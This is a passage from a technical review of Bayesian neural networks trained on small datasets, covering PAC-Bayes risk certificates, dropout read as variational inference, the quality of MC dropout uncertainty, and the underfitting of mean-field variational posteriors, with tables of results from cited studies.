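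For networks with between 326,000 and 2.4 million weights, the bounds on the error rate ranged from 16% to 22%. The error on test images was a little over 3% with weights sampled from $q$, and between 1.3% and 1.8% for the original networks. These bounds are loose, but unlike a count of the weights, they depend on what the network has learned. With 471,000 weights and the correct labels, the KL divergence was 5,144 nats, or about 0.01 per weight. When Dziugaite and Roy trained a network of the same design on random labels, it memorised them, the KL divergence rose to 201,131 nats, and the bound exceeded 100%.

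Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues obtained much tighter bounds, which they call risk certificates. They used training objectives derived from sharper inequalities and, more importantly, a prior learned from data. They trained a point estimate on half of the training set and centred the prior on it. They then trained $q$ on all the data and computed the certificate from the half not used for the prior. The bound remains valid because the prior does not depend on those examples.

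They also tested the Bayes by Backprop objective with a tunable factor on the KL term. The table gives their results for a convolutional network on all ten MNIST digits, with 60,000 training images. "Bound" is the objective derived from their new quadratic bound.

| Prior centred on | Objective | Certificate | Error, random weights | Error, mean weights | Error, vote of 100 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
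| Random weights | Bound | 21.65% | 5.13% | 2.57% | 2.61% |
| Random weights | Bayes by Backprop | 36.45% | 1.54% | 0.88% | 0.92% |
| Weights from half the data | Bound | 1.55% | 1.04% | 1.05% | 1.04% |
| Weights from half the data | Bayes by Backprop | 5.38% | 1.04% | 0.82% | 0.82% |

An ordinary network with dropout had an error of 0.92%. On 10,000 test images, differences of about 0.1 points could easily be chance.

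A certificate of 1.55% for a network with a measured error of 1.04% is impressive, but nearly all of the learning took place in the prior. The point estimate trained on half the data already had an error of 1.04%, and the posterior's KL divergence from the prior was only about 0.0001 nats per example. In effect, the certificate came from testing an ordinary network on the half of the data it hadn't seen. Bayes by Backprop made better use of that second half and lowered the error to 0.82%, but its certificate was more than three times as high.

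When the prior was centred on random weights, minimising the bound gave worse predictions than Bayes by Backprop. For Bayes by Backprop, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues had tried multiplying the KL term by factors between 0.00001 and 0.1, so its weight was at most a tenth of its weight in the ELBO. The full KL term can regularise much too strongly for good predictions, even if the guarantee requires it.

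The last two columns show that, in every row, a single network with the mean weights was about as accurate as a vote of 100 networks drawn from $q$. Any effect variational training had on accuracy here therefore came from changing the means. This is regularisation in the same sense as an L2 penalty, and a user could keep it while predicting with a point estimate. However, the comparison covers only accuracy on a large, easy dataset, and averaging may still improve the predicted probabilities.

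When data is scarce, a more practical benefit of the certificate is that it can be used to choose settings without a validation set. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues trained more than 600 versions of a network on 6,000 images, a tenth of the MNIST training set, varying the prior's scale, the dropout rate and the optimiser's settings. Versions with lower certificates tended to have lower test errors, so the researchers used the certificate to choose the settings in their other experiments. The correlation was weaker when predictions used only the mean weights, which the bound does not cover. The ordinary network, which had no useful certificate, needed 2,400 images for validation.

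Theorists are still tightening these bounds, for example in *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates* (2025), but the bounds remain loose with only 100 examples. Suppose half of the examples train the prior and the other half evaluate the certificate. Even if $q$ stays at the prior and makes no errors on the second 50, the tighter form of the bound certifies only that the error rate is below about 11%, with 95% confidence. Using the same 50 examples as an ordinary test set would lower that limit to about 6%. The advantage of the PAC-Bayes certificate is that $q$ can still learn from those 50 examples, but each nat of KL divergence this adds raises the certified error by nearly two percentage points.

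## Dropout as a penalty and as an approximate posterior

Dropout also adds noise to a network during training, but unlike Bayes by Backprop it needs no extra parameters. It was first used to prevent overfitting, and researchers later reinterpreted it as variational inference. If this interpretation is right, anyone who trains with dropout already has an approximate posterior over the weights, and more elaborate methods have less to add.

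### How dropout works

At each training step, dropout switches off each hidden unit independently with probability $p$, and often some of the inputs as well. In *Dropout*, Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014) choose which units to drop anew for every example. The remaining units compute the prediction, and only their weights receive a gradient from that example. A network with $n$ units contains $2^n$ of these "thinned" networks, which all share weights.

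At prediction time, standard dropout keeps every unit on and multiplies each unit's outgoing weights by $1-p$, so that the next layer receives the same average input as during training. This is called weight scaling. An equivalent method divides the surviving outputs by $1-p$ during training and leaves the weights unchanged at prediction time. MC dropout instead averages the predictions from many passes, each with units dropped at random.

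Srivastava and colleagues often got the best results when they dropped about half of the hidden units and 20% of the inputs. They think dropout works because a unit that cannot rely on any other particular unit has to be useful by itself, and so is less likely to join a complicated combination that fits only the training set. Training takes two to three times as long because the gradients are noisier. Replacing the on-or-off noise with Gaussian noise of the same mean and variance, again multiplied by each unit's output, gave an error of 0.95% on MNIST, compared with 1.08% for ordinary dropout.

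### The penalty in linear regression

In linear regression, one can work out the average effect of the noise exactly. Multiply each input $x_{ij}$ (input $j$ of example $i$) by a random number $r_{ij}$ that is zero with probability $p$ and $1/(1-p)$ otherwise. This number has mean 1 and variance $p/(1-p)$. The prediction $\sum_j w_j r_{ij} x_{ij}$ therefore has the same mean as without dropout, and its variance is $\frac{p}{1-p}\sum_j w_j^2 x_{ij}^2$. The expected squared error is the squared error of the mean plus this variance, so over all the examples

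$$\mathbb{E}\sum_i\Big(y_i - \sum_j w_j r_{ij}x_{ij}\Big)^2 = \sum_i\Big(y_i - \sum_j w_j x_{ij}\Big)^2 + \frac{p}{1-p}\sum_j w_j^2 \sum_i x_{ij}^2$$

The last term is an L2 penalty, scaled by the size of each input. Recording a length in centimetres instead of metres makes the input 100 times larger and the matching weight 100 times smaller, which changes an ordinary L2 penalty but not the dropout penalty. If all the inputs have the same average squared size, the dropout penalty is identical to an ordinary L2 penalty. Because its penalty is L2, dropout in linear regression can't discard irrelevant inputs the way an L1 penalty can.

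The sum over $i$ also makes the penalty grow with the dataset. In the one-weight model, where every input is 1, minimising the expression above gives $\hat w = (1-p)\,\bar y$ for any number of examples. With two examples, a drop rate of one third gives the same estimate as the L2 penalty with $\alpha = 1$. With 100 examples, the L2 penalty shrinks the average by only 1%, but dropout still shrinks it by a third. Matching the L2 penalty would require $p = \alpha/(n+\alpha)$, so a drop rate tuned on a large dataset is probably too low for a small one.

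### Rare inputs and confident predictions

Wager, Wang and Liang (2013), in *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization*, extended this result to generalised linear models, which include logistic regression. In these models, the NLL depends on the weights through a convex function $A$ of the score $w \cdot x_i$, and dropout on the inputs adds a penalty of approximately

$$R(w) \approx \frac{1}{2}\,\frac{p}{1-p}\sum_i A''(w \cdot x_i) \sum_j x_{ij}^2 w_j^2$$

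For linear regression with unit noise, $A''$ is 1 and the formula is exact. It is half the earlier expression because the NLL contains half the squared error. For logistic regression, $A''$ is $\hat y_i(1-\hat y_i)$, where $\hat y_i$ is the predicted probability of "yes". This factor is 0.25 for a prediction of 50% and 0.0475 for a prediction of 95%. A weight therefore adds little to the penalty if the model is confident whenever the weight's input is nonzero, and it adds nothing on examples where that input is zero. This makes dropout suit problems such as document classification, where a rare word may strongly indicate the class.

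Wager and colleagues tested this with only 75 training examples. Each had 50 useful inputs, active 4% of the time, and 1,000 irrelevant inputs that were always active. All inputs had the same average squared size, so dropout could not gain an advantage by rescaling them. With both penalties tuned, dropout correctly classified 73% of the test examples that had an active useful input, and L2 correctly classified 66%. Over all test examples, the figures were 55% and 53%, because four fifths contained no information about the label. This is a real gain on a very small sample, but they designed the problem to suit dropout.

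On six real text datasets, dropout was 0.6 to 1.9 percentage points more accurate than L2. The dropout penalty does not depend on the labels, so unlabelled documents can help estimate it, which is useful when labelling is expensive. Adding unlabelled documents raised accuracy by another 0.5 to 1.4 points on five of the datasets and lowered it by 0.9 on the sixth. All of these gains came from a better penalty on a single setting of the weights.

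Networks with hidden layers have no such simple formula. In *Analytic theory of dropout regularization*, Mori and Mignacco (2025) derived equations for how a student network with one hidden layer learns from a teacher network. Each hidden unit's weights contain some signal and some random error. Without dropout, the units train on the same examples and pick up similar errors, which add up in the output. With dropout, each training step leaves out a random subset of the units, so their errors are less alike and partly cancel. In one case with noisy labels, each unit matched the teacher less closely than without dropout, but the network as a whole predicted much better.

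The best drop rate was close to zero when the labels had no noise, and it rose with the noise. Too much dropout could also keep the hidden units from specialising. But the student was trained on each example only once, so it could not memorise a small training set. The theory covers dropout's effect on noise but doesn't cover training a network thousands of times on the same 100 examples.

### Dropout as variational inference

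Gal and Ghahramani (2016), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, argued that dropout training already maximises an approximate ELBO. Switching off a unit has the same effect as setting all its outgoing weights to zero. If $m$ is the vector of those weights before dropout, let $q$ be the distribution that gives them the value $m$ with probability $1-p$ and zero with probability $p$. Each run of the network with dropout then uses one sample of the weights from $q$, so the ordinary training loss is an unbiased estimate of the ELBO's likelihood term.

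The KL term becomes an L2 penalty. Under a Gaussian prior with precision $\alpha$, the negative log prior density of a weight vector $w$ is $\alpha\|w\|^2/2$ plus a constant. Its average over $q$ is $(1-p)\,\alpha\|m\|^2/2$ plus the same constant, because $w$ equals $m$ with probability $1-p$ and zero otherwise. The rest of the KL term depends only on $p$, which the user fixes. Dropout with weight decay therefore has the same objective as variational inference with on-off weights, and MC dropout estimates the predictive distribution by averaging over $q$. Gal and Ghahramani originally described the model as a deep Gaussian process, which defines a distribution over functions directly, but the same argument works for a Bayesian neural network.

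For regression, they add the noise variance to the variance of the passes. With a weight decay of $\lambda$ on the average loss, the implied noise variance is

$$\frac{1}{\tau} = \frac{2n\lambda}{(1-p)\,\alpha}$$

If a user keeps $\lambda$, $p$ and $\alpha$ the same and reduces the dataset from 10,000 examples to 100, the implied noise variance falls by a factor of 100. A weight-decay setting copied from a larger problem can therefore make the error bars much too narrow.

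### A spread that does not shrink

Ian Osband objected in 2016 that with a fixed drop rate, the spread of the dropout distribution does not shrink as data accumulate. For example, in the one-weight model with unit noise and a standard Gaussian prior, the best value of $m$ is the L2 estimate, $n\bar y/(n+1)$. If 100 examples average 2 and $p$ is one half, the weight is either 1.98 or zero, with equal probability. The exact posterior has a mean of 1.98 and a standard deviation of 0.10, but the dropout distribution has a mean and a standard deviation of 0.99. Its spread would be almost the same with a million examples.

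The effect is smaller in a wide network, where many units contribute to each prediction. If 100 identical inputs each have a hundredth of the total weight and dropout removes each with probability 0.5, the prediction's standard deviation is about 10% of its mean. That figure depends on the drop rate and the number of inputs, but still not on the number of training examples.

Training does not fit the drop rate $p$ in MC dropout, as the tutorial *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics* (2023) points out. The user could choose it to suit the dataset, but people often choose it for accuracy. *Bayesian classification of astronomical spectra with class uncertainties* (2026) reports a grid search in which accuracy was highest for drop rates between 8% and 18%, and uses the most accurate setting, 12.5%, to produce its uncertainties. The most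 accurate rate may not give a spread of predictions that matches the real uncertainty.

### Learning the drop rate

The main reply to Osband's objection is to learn the dropout rate, which Kingma and colleagues did for Gaussian noise in a method they call variational dropout. Multiplying an input by Gaussian noise with mean 1 and variance $a$ is like giving a weight with mean $\theta$ a Gaussian distribution with variance $a\theta^2$. A drop rate of $p$ corresponds to $a = p/(1-p)$, so a rate of one half gives a standard deviation of $|\theta|$. Variational dropout can maximise the ELBO over both $a$ and $\theta$, with a separate $a$ for each layer, unit or weight.

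Ordinary dropout has no term that penalises large weights, so it can match an ELBO only if the KL divergence does not depend on $\theta$. Kingma and colleagues showed that only the log-uniform prior meets this condition. Its density is proportional to $1/|w|$, which makes a weight as likely to lie between 0.01 and 0.1 as between 1 and 10. The KL term then limits the number of significant digits in a weight but not its size.

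Concrete dropout keeps the on-off switches, but during training it replaces them with a continuous approximation so that gradient descent can adjust the rate (*A Bayesian Neural Network based on Dropout Regulation*, 2021). The table gives the standard deviation of the weight in the one-weight model when the examples average 2. The "learned" columns use the best rate under each method's objective. The Gaussian version uses the log-uniform prior, and the others use the standard Gaussian prior.

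| Examples | Exact posterior | On-off, rate fixed at 0.5 | On-off, learned rate | Gaussian noise, learned variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.79 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.91 | 0.0002 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.99 | below $10^{-40}$ | 0.10 |

Learning the variance of Gaussian noise solves the problem here, giving a spread that is too wide with two examples but almost exact with 100. Learning an on-off rate makes the spread shrink far too fast, because the weight can only be $m$ or zero, and ten examples that average 2 practically rule out zero. In a wide layer, losing one unit matters less, so the learned rate would fall more slowly. Even then, a single rate for a whole layer cannot make one weight more uncertain than another of the same size.

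In tests on the full MNIST training set, Kingma and colleagues found that learned dropout rates performed at least as well as fixed ones at every network size. The advantage was largest for small networks, where ordinary dropout underfitted and the algorithm learned much lower rates. Dividing the KL term by three improved the results further. These tests used tens of thousands of images, so they give no direct evidence about small datasets.

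### Whether there is a posterior to approximate

Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani (2018) showed in *Variational Bayesian dropout* that the Gaussian version has a more basic fault, because its log-uniform prior generally does not lead to a proper posterior. The prior is improper, meaning that its total probability is infinite. Some improper priors still lead to a proper posterior, but the density of this one rises so steeply near zero that even a tiny interval around zero has infinite probability. The likelihood is usually positive there, so the product of prior and likelihood also has an infinite total and cannot be normalized. Variational dropout then has no posterior to approximate.

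Cutting off the prior at very small and very large weights gives a proper posterior, but that posterior depends on where the cuts are. Hron and colleagues consider a logistic regression with one weight and a single example, with input 1 and label "yes". The posterior mean is about 11 if the prior allows weight sizes from 0.01 to 100, and about 72 if it allows sizes from 0.001 to 1,000.

They conclude that variational dropout is a form of penalised maximum likelihood. The penalty increases with the ratio of a weight's squared mean to its variance, so it favours means near zero and large variances. The method may well predict accurately, but the Bayesian argument does not explain why, nor does it justify using the full KL term rather than a third of it. *Variational Bayesian Dropout with a Hierarchical Prior* (2018) proposes a proper two-level prior that keeps the KL divergence finite.

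With on-off weights, the KL divergence between the dropout distribution and a Gaussian prior is undefined, because dropout puts all its probability on separate points and the prior gives any single point zero probability. To avoid this, Gal and Ghahramani replaced each point with a very narrow Gaussian, and Gal later suggested restricting the weights to a fine grid. Hron and colleagues proved that both approaches lead to the same objective after subtracting a constant that grows without limit, which better justifies the training procedure. But that objective is no longer a lower bound on the log marginal likelihood, so there is less reason to trust it for choosing the prior. They suggest that this may be why users of MC dropout usually have to tune the prior on a validation set, which is a serious drawback with 100 examples.

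*Is MC Dropout Bayesian?* (Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues, 2021) compared the shape of the MC dropout distribution with that of the exact posterior for a linear model with ten weights. The exact posterior was a Gaussian with a single peak. MC dropout produced 1,024 separate models, one for each combination of weights switched on or off. None was the true model, which therefore had zero probability, and the divergence of the dropout distribution from the exact posterior was infinite. The divergence for several Gaussian approximations was between 0.8 and 4.2 nats.

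The zero probability is weak evidence against using MC dropout for prediction, since any finite ensemble of networks has the same property. A stronger objection is that the 1,024 models do not reflect what the data leave uncertain. Training fits only one vector of weights, and the other models are copies of it with some weights set to zero. Le Folgoc and colleagues suggest a different interpretation, in which dropout adds an on-off switch to each weight and draws the switches from their prior instead of fitting them to the data.

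### Dropout on small sets of digits

Srivastava and colleagues trained a network with about four million weights on 100, 500, 1,000, 5,000, 10,000 and 50,000 MNIST images, with and without dropout. Dropout gave no improvement with 100 or 500 images. As the training set grew, the benefit increased and then declined. They argued that the network could memorise a few hundred images despite the noise from dropout, and that it was less prone to overfitting when the training set was very large.

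The experiment is good evidence that the usual dropout settings do not protect a large network from overfitting when data are very scarce. It does not rule out dropout for a few hundred examples, because it used the same drop rates, 50% for hidden units and 20% for inputs, at every training set size. The linear analysis suggests that a smaller training set needs a higher rate, and a smaller network might also have done better.

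With the full training set, dropout clearly beat the other penalties. Srivastava and colleagues tuned each method on a validation set and measured these errors:

| Method | Test error |
|---|---|
| L2 | 1.62% |
| L2, with L1 added late in training | 1.60% |
| Limit on the size of each unit's incoming weights | 1.35% |
| Dropout and L2 | 1.25% |
| Dropout and the limit on incoming weights | 1.05% |

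They also tested whether averaging predictions over multiple dropout passes improved on weight scaling. It took about 50 passes to match the error of a single pass with scaled weights, and further passes gave only a slight improvement, within one standard deviation. In this fully connected network, nearly all of dropout's benefit came from its effect on training. On a gene-splicing dataset in the same paper, a Bayesian neural network did better than dropout.

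Averaging mattered much more in a convolutional network. In *Bayesian Convolutional Neural Networks with Bernoulli Approximate Variational Inference*, Gal and Ghahramani (2015) tested LeNet, an early network for recognising digits, with dropout either after every layer or only in the fully connected layers at the end. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the network with dropout after every layer did very badly with weight scaling. When Gal and Ghahramani instead averaged 50 passes through the same trained network, it did better than all the others.

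They suspect pooling is responsible. A pooling layer often outputs the largest of several neighbouring values. Suppose four values are all 1 and each drops to zero with probability one half. The largest is still 1 unless all four drop out, so its average is 0.94, but weight scaling gives 0.5. Here, averaging corrects an error that weight scaling introduces, which is not the same as a benefit from representing uncertainty about the weights.

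Gal and Ghahramani then reduced the MNIST training set, keeping the drop rate at 50%. With 15,000 digits, the network with dropout only at the end and weight scaling began to overfit, while the one with dropout after every layer and MC averaging did not and was more accurate. With 1,875 digits, both overfitted, and Gal and Ghahramani concluded that such small datasets need other forms of regularisation. The networks differed in both where they applied dropout and how they predicted, so the result at 15,000 digits does not separate the effect of averaging from that of the extra dropout. The comparison on the smaller sets also did not include a network without dropout.

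A cleaner test used three published networks for CIFAR-10 and changed only the method of prediction. Averaging the predictions from 100 dropout passes instead of scaling the weights reduced the error from 10.43% to 10.27%, from 9.37% to 9.32% and from 7.95% to 7.71%. The same change gave no improvement on ImageNet.

### Uncertainty from 15, 50 and 150 points

*Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation* (Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik, 2025) tests the quality of MC dropout's uncertainty estimates on much smaller datasets. Each has 15, 50 or 150 noisy points generated from a wavy curve, with a gap in the middle of the data. The paper compares MC dropout, in a network with two hidden layers of 32 units, with a Gaussian process and a Bayesian neural network sampled by a form of HMC.

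All three methods fitted the curve better as the number of points increased. The Gaussian process and the Bayesian network had narrow error bars near the data and wide ones in the gap and beyond the ends. MC dropout's error bars had about the same width everywhere, so they did not indicate when a prediction was far from any training example.

The form of the noise helps to explain this. If the final layer adds up unit outputs $h_j(x)$ with weights $w_j$, dropout on those units gives the prediction a variance of

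$$\frac{p}{1-p}\sum_j w_j^2\,h_j(x)^2$$

The variance under dropout depends on how strongly the units respond to $x$. It does not depend directly on whether any training points lie near $x$, as the variance in exact Bayesian linear regression does.

The study tests only simple artificial functions, and the drop rate in the one-dimensional tests was always 15%. It does not give prediction errors for all three methods side by side, so it is evidence against MC dropout's error bars rather than its accuracy. In a two-dimensional test, Djupskås and colleagues gave the Gaussian process 500 points and the dropout network 10,000, so that the methods would fit the sampled region about equally well. The dropout network's predictions were far off in a region without data, but their variance there was no larger than elsewhere.

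The results also depended on the network's random starting weights. Over 100 starts, the mean squared error averaged 0.384, with a standard deviation of 0.156. When Djupskås and colleagues combined predictions from several starts, the error bars widened in the gap and beyond the data, because the networks' predictions differed most there. The pattern most resembled that of the Bayesian methods when the networks were trained without dropout.

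## What independent weight distributions do with little data

Bayes by Backprop and IVON both fit a mean-field posterior, in which the weights are independent. Averaging over this posterior can help only if it is close enough to the true one. When the network is large and the dataset is small, the best mean-field posterior can move only a tiny amount per weight from the prior.

### A limit on the KL term

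With a Gaussian prior, the prior is itself one of the distributions that the algorithm could choose as $q$. The best ELBO is therefore at least as high as the prior's. The prior's KL term is zero, so its ELBO is just its average log-likelihood. Coker, Bruinsma and colleagues (2022), in *Wide Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data*, rearrange this into a bound on the optimal distribution $q^*$:

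$$\mathrm{KL}[q^*\,\|\,p] \le \mathbb{E}_{q^*}[\log P(D \mid w)] - \mathbb{E}_{p}[\log P(D \mid w)]$$

The KL divergence from the prior can't exceed the improvement in average log-likelihood over the prior.

Suppose the training set is 60 MNIST digits, and networks drawn from the prior give every class a probability of about 10%. The prior's average log-likelihood is then about $-60 \ln 10$, or −138 nats. A classifier's log-likelihood cannot exceed zero, so the KL divergence is at most about 138 nats. A network with three hidden layers of 1,000 units has about 2.8 million weights, so the average is at most about 0.00005 nats per weight.

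Giving one weight a mean of one prior standard deviation and a tenth of the prior's spread adds 2.31 nats to the KL divergence from the prior, so 138 nats would be enough for about 60 such weights. If all 138 nats went into shifting the means, divided equally among the 3,010 hidden and output units, the average input to a unit would be at most about 0.3 times the standard deviation of its random noise. Reducing the noise by halving the spread of the 10,000 weights in the output layer alone would add about 3,200 nats.

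The network therefore stays close to its prior and underfits. A poor fit also lowers the limit on the KL divergence. If the average loss falls only from 2.3 to 1.3 nats per digit, the divergence can be at most about 60 nats.

The limit of 138 depends on the prior and the likelihood. A prior that produces confident random guesses has a much worse average log-likelihood, so the limit is higher. In regression, the limit also rises as the assumed noise falls. With a noise variance of 0.01, and with answers and prior outputs that are typically of size one, each example can add as much as 100 nats to the limit.

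### Why independence makes the limit matter

The exact posterior obeys the same limit, because the log marginal likelihood is at least the prior's average log-likelihood. The limit therefore can't fully explain underfitting. Kurle, Herbrich and colleagues (2022) show in *On the detrimental effect of invariances in the likelihood for variational inference*, using a model they can solve exactly, that the rest comes from the independence assumption.

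Their model predicts a single number as the average of $K$ weights. The likelihood depends only on this average, so the data determine only one direction out of $K$. Kurle and colleagues scale the prior variance with $K$ so that the prior for the prediction is the same for any $K$. With unit noise and a prior variance of one for the prediction, this is the one-weight model from earlier sections, written with $K$ weights instead of one. After $n$ examples, the exact posterior variance of the prediction is $1/(n+1)$ for any $K$, but the best mean-field posterior gives $K/(n+K)$. The table shows the standard deviations.

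| Weights | 2 examples, exact | 2 examples, mean-field | 100 examples, exact | 100 examples, mean-field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.58 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 100 | 0.58 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.71 |
| 1,000 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.95 |

With 1,000 weights, the mean-field posterior is almost as uncertain about the prediction after 100 examples as it was before. The exact posterior can reduce the variance of the prediction to a third by narrowing in one direction, which adds 0.216 nats to the KL divergence from the prior. A mean-field posterior has to narrow the distribution of every weight by the same factor, which adds 0.216 nats per weight, or 216 nats in total. With two examples, the narrower prediction improves the expected log-likelihood by only 0.67 nats, so the ELBO is higher if the weight distributions stay near the prior.

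The mean-field posterior still has exactly the right mean in this model, so only its uncertainty is wrong. That error is large enough to make averaging over the posterior worse than using the L2 point estimate. With 1,000 weights and 100 examples, averaging gives an expected loss 0.088 nats above the best possible, compared with 0.005 nats for the point estimate.

Kurle and colleagues show that neural networks have the same kind of redundancy. A hidden unit's output depends only on the weighted sum of its inputs, and many changes to its weights leave that sum the same. With 60 training digits, the weights of a first-layer unit with 784 inputs can change in at least 724 linearly independent directions without affecting its output on any training example. There are more of these directions when there are fewer examples.

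### Too uncertain near the data, too sure elsewhere

Textbooks usually warn of the opposite error, that mean-field posteriors are too narrow. *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (Odgers, Riegler and colleagues, 2026) explains how both errors can occur. Suppose a linear model has two weights, a standard Gaussian prior and unit noise, and both of its training examples have the input (1, 1). The data determine the sum of the weights fairly well but not their difference. The exact posterior variance of each weight is 0.6 and the mean-field variance is 0.33, so the mean-field posterior is too narrow.

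For a new input of (1, 1), however, the exact variance of the prediction is 0.4 and the mean-field variance is 0.67, so the mean-field posterior is too uncertain about an input that resembles the training data. For an input of (1, −1), which is unlike anything in the training set, the exact variance is 2 but the mean-field variance is still 0.67, so the mean-field posterior is too confident.

Odgers and colleagues proved that in linear regression with an equal-variance Gaussian prior, the mean-field variance is never too small on average over the training inputs. They also proved that the ratio of mean-field to exact variance averages exactly one over the principal directions of the exact posterior. In the example, the two ratios are 1.67 and 0.33. In high dimensions, many directions can have too little variance, and the few directions that the data determine then have far too much. When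 all the training inputs lay along one line in 1,024 dimensions, the mean-field prediction was almost the same as the prior's, and its NLL was much worse than the MAP weights' NLL.

Shrinking all the variances by a common factor corrected the predictions near the training data, but not everywhere. On real regression datasets, inputs unlike the training data always needed less shrinkage than inputs similar to it, and often needed larger variances instead.

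Odgers and colleagues also trained two small neural networks with IVON on the same noisy sine wave. Both fitted the data reasonably well, but the network with 512 units per layer had much wider error bars than the one with 16. The linear theory predicts this, although they had no exact posterior for the networks to compare against.

### Hidden units that switch off

Training can also lower the KL term by removing hidden units. In *Overpruning in Variational Bayesian Neural Networks*, Trippe and Turner (2018) trained a mean-field network with 50 tanh units on Boston Housing, a dataset of 506 house prices with 13 inputs. In 39 of the 50 units, the distribution of the outgoing weight concentrated at zero and the distributions of all the incoming weights returned to the prior.

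If a unit's outgoing weight is zero, its incoming weights have no effect on the prediction and can return to the prior without making the fit worse. Each unit here has 14 incoming parameters, counting the bias, and one outgoing weight. Holding the outgoing weight near zero, with a hundredth of the prior's standard deviation, contributes about 4 nats to the KL divergence from the prior. If the incoming parameters had contributed 2.3 nats each, returning all 14 to the prior would remove about 32 nats.

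Trippe and Turner call this over-pruning because it made the predictions worse. During training the ELBO kept improving, but the NLL of the averaged predictions fell at first and then rose. It rose even on the training data, which is a sign of underfitting.

They then checked whether poor optimisation was to blame. They generated 5, 25 or 100 data points from a network with known weights, and started training at those weights with very small spreads. The algorithm still pruned many units, and more when there were fewer data points. The fitted functions became a few steps, one for each surviving unit. With five data points, an accurate posterior would be very wide for most of the outgoing weights, but the fitted one was narrowly concentrated at zero.

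Over-pruning may explain why more flexible distributions sometimes predict worse. Trippe and Turner compared several methods on small regression datasets, using the same 50-unit architecture. "Fixed noise" learns the weights' means but sets their spreads by tuning. "Full covariance" allows any correlations between weights in the same layer. The table shows the test NLL (lower is better) for the four datasets with about 1,000 examples or fewer.

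| Dataset | Examples | MAP | Fixed noise | Mean-field | Full covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yacht | 308 | 1.14 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 2.26 |
| Boston Housing | 506 | 2.68 | 2.54 | 2.62 | 2.89 |
| Energy | 768 | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 1.16 |
| Concrete | 1,030 | 4.29 | 3.07 | 3.00 | 3.24 |

The mean-field network had a lower NLL than MAP on all four datasets, although the difference was within the margin of error on Yacht and Boston Housing. So a mean-field posterior can be of some use in a network this small. But learning a separate spread for each weight gave no clear benefit over fixed noise, which can't prune units by making their outgoing weights precise.

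Full covariance did worst on three of the datasets, even though it can represent every mean-field posterior. This result is weaker evidence because Trippe and Turner could not use the local reparameterisation trick with full covariance, so the gradients were probably noisier.

### Wide networks return to the prior

Pruning is impractical in the 2.8-million-weight network, where each unit in the last hidden layer has ten outgoing weights and silencing a thousand units would incur a penalty of thousands of nats. Coker and colleagues proved that, for a fixed dataset and Gaussian noise, the predictions of the best mean-field posterior instead converge to those of the prior as the width $M$ grows. The predictions of the exact posterior converge to a Gaussian process that does fit the data. The theorem covers fully connected networks of any depth with a standard Gaussian prior, in which each layer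 divides its sums by $\sqrt{M}$. The activation function must be odd, like tanh, meaning that flipping the sign of its input flips the sign of its output.

For one hidden layer, the proof that the average prediction goes to zero has three steps:

1. The KL term has a limit that does not depend on the width. It contains half the sum of the squared means, so that sum is limited too.
2. If a unit's incoming weights all have mean zero, its input is equally likely to be positive or negative. An odd activation then has an average output of zero. The average outputs of the hidden units can therefore be large only if the incoming means are large.
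3. Because the layers are independent, the network's average output is the average outgoing weights times the average hidden outputs, divided by $\sqrt{M}$. The first two steps limit both factors, so the result shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{M}$.

The third step fails for the exact posterior because the outgoing weights are correlated with the hidden units they multiply. The average of their product can then be large even if the weights and the hidden units each average zero.

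For one hidden layer and an input $x$ with $d$ components, Coker and colleagues give the bound

$$\|\text{average output}\| \le \frac{2}{3}\sqrt{\frac{1 + \|x\|^2/d}{M}}\;\mathrm{KL}[q\,\|\,p]$$

With a KL divergence of 138 nats, 1,000 units and inputs of typical size one, the bound is about 4, which is too large to be very informative. Reducing it to 0.1 would require about 1.7 million units. The bounds are even looser for deeper networks, and Coker and colleagues say they are too loose for networks of ordinary size.

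In their experiments, though, convergence was much faster than the bounds require. With two training points with target values of −1 and +1, the average prediction was within about 0.01 of the prior's once the network had more than 1,000 units. On several real and synthetic datasets, test error increased with width. An earlier version of the work, *Wide Mean-Field Variational Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data* (Coker, Pan and Doshi-Velez, 2021), found the same drift towards the prior with 27 winning times from Olympic marathons. Starting training from different values, including means that already fitted the data, made little difference.

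The theorem does not extend to ReLU, because a ReLU unit's average output is positive and depends on the input even when all the weight means are zero. If every outgoing weight has a mean of $1/\sqrt{M}$, the squared means sum to one and add only half a nat to the KL divergence from the prior, yet the average prediction changes by an amount that does not shrink with width. Coker and colleagues used this to construct a dataset on which a very wide ReLU network does not return to its prior. But this gives the network only one function it can learn with such a small increase in KL divergence, and most datasets do not match that function. On the dataset with two training points, the ReLU network's predictions stayed close to the prior. On the other datasets, it was unclear whether the predictions were converging to the prior, but wider ReLU networks still fitted the data worse.

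### Depth and expressiveness

Researchers have also studied what a mean-field posterior can represent, regardless of what the training algorithm finds. Foong and colleagues showed in 2020 that a mean-field network with a single hidden layer of ReLU units can't be confident in two regions and very uncertain between them, even if the training data form two clusters with nothing in the gap. This matters for small datasets, which tend to have large gaps.

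They also proved that two hidden layers remove the restriction, so a wide enough network can match any pattern of means and variances. Farquhar and colleagues, also in 2020, went further and argued that deep networks don't need correlated weights. Multiplying two matrices of independent weights produces a matrix with correlated entries, so depth can create the correlations that the mean-field posterior leaves out. As Kurle and colleagues describe the result, a mean-field network with at least two hidden layers can come arbitrarily close to any true posterior over the function's values.

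Coker and colleagues reply that the existence of a good mean-field posterior does not mean that it has the highest ELBO. The expressiveness results need a wide network, but for a fixed dataset and an odd activation, the optimum reverts to the prior when the network is wide enough. Perfect training would not help, because the bad solution has the higher ELBO. Deeper networks may need to be wider before this happens, since the guarantee for $L$ hidden layers requires the width $M$ to grow faster than $n^{L+1}$. They leave open whether this requirement reflects how deeper networks behave or only a loose proof.

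### Reducing the weight of the KL term

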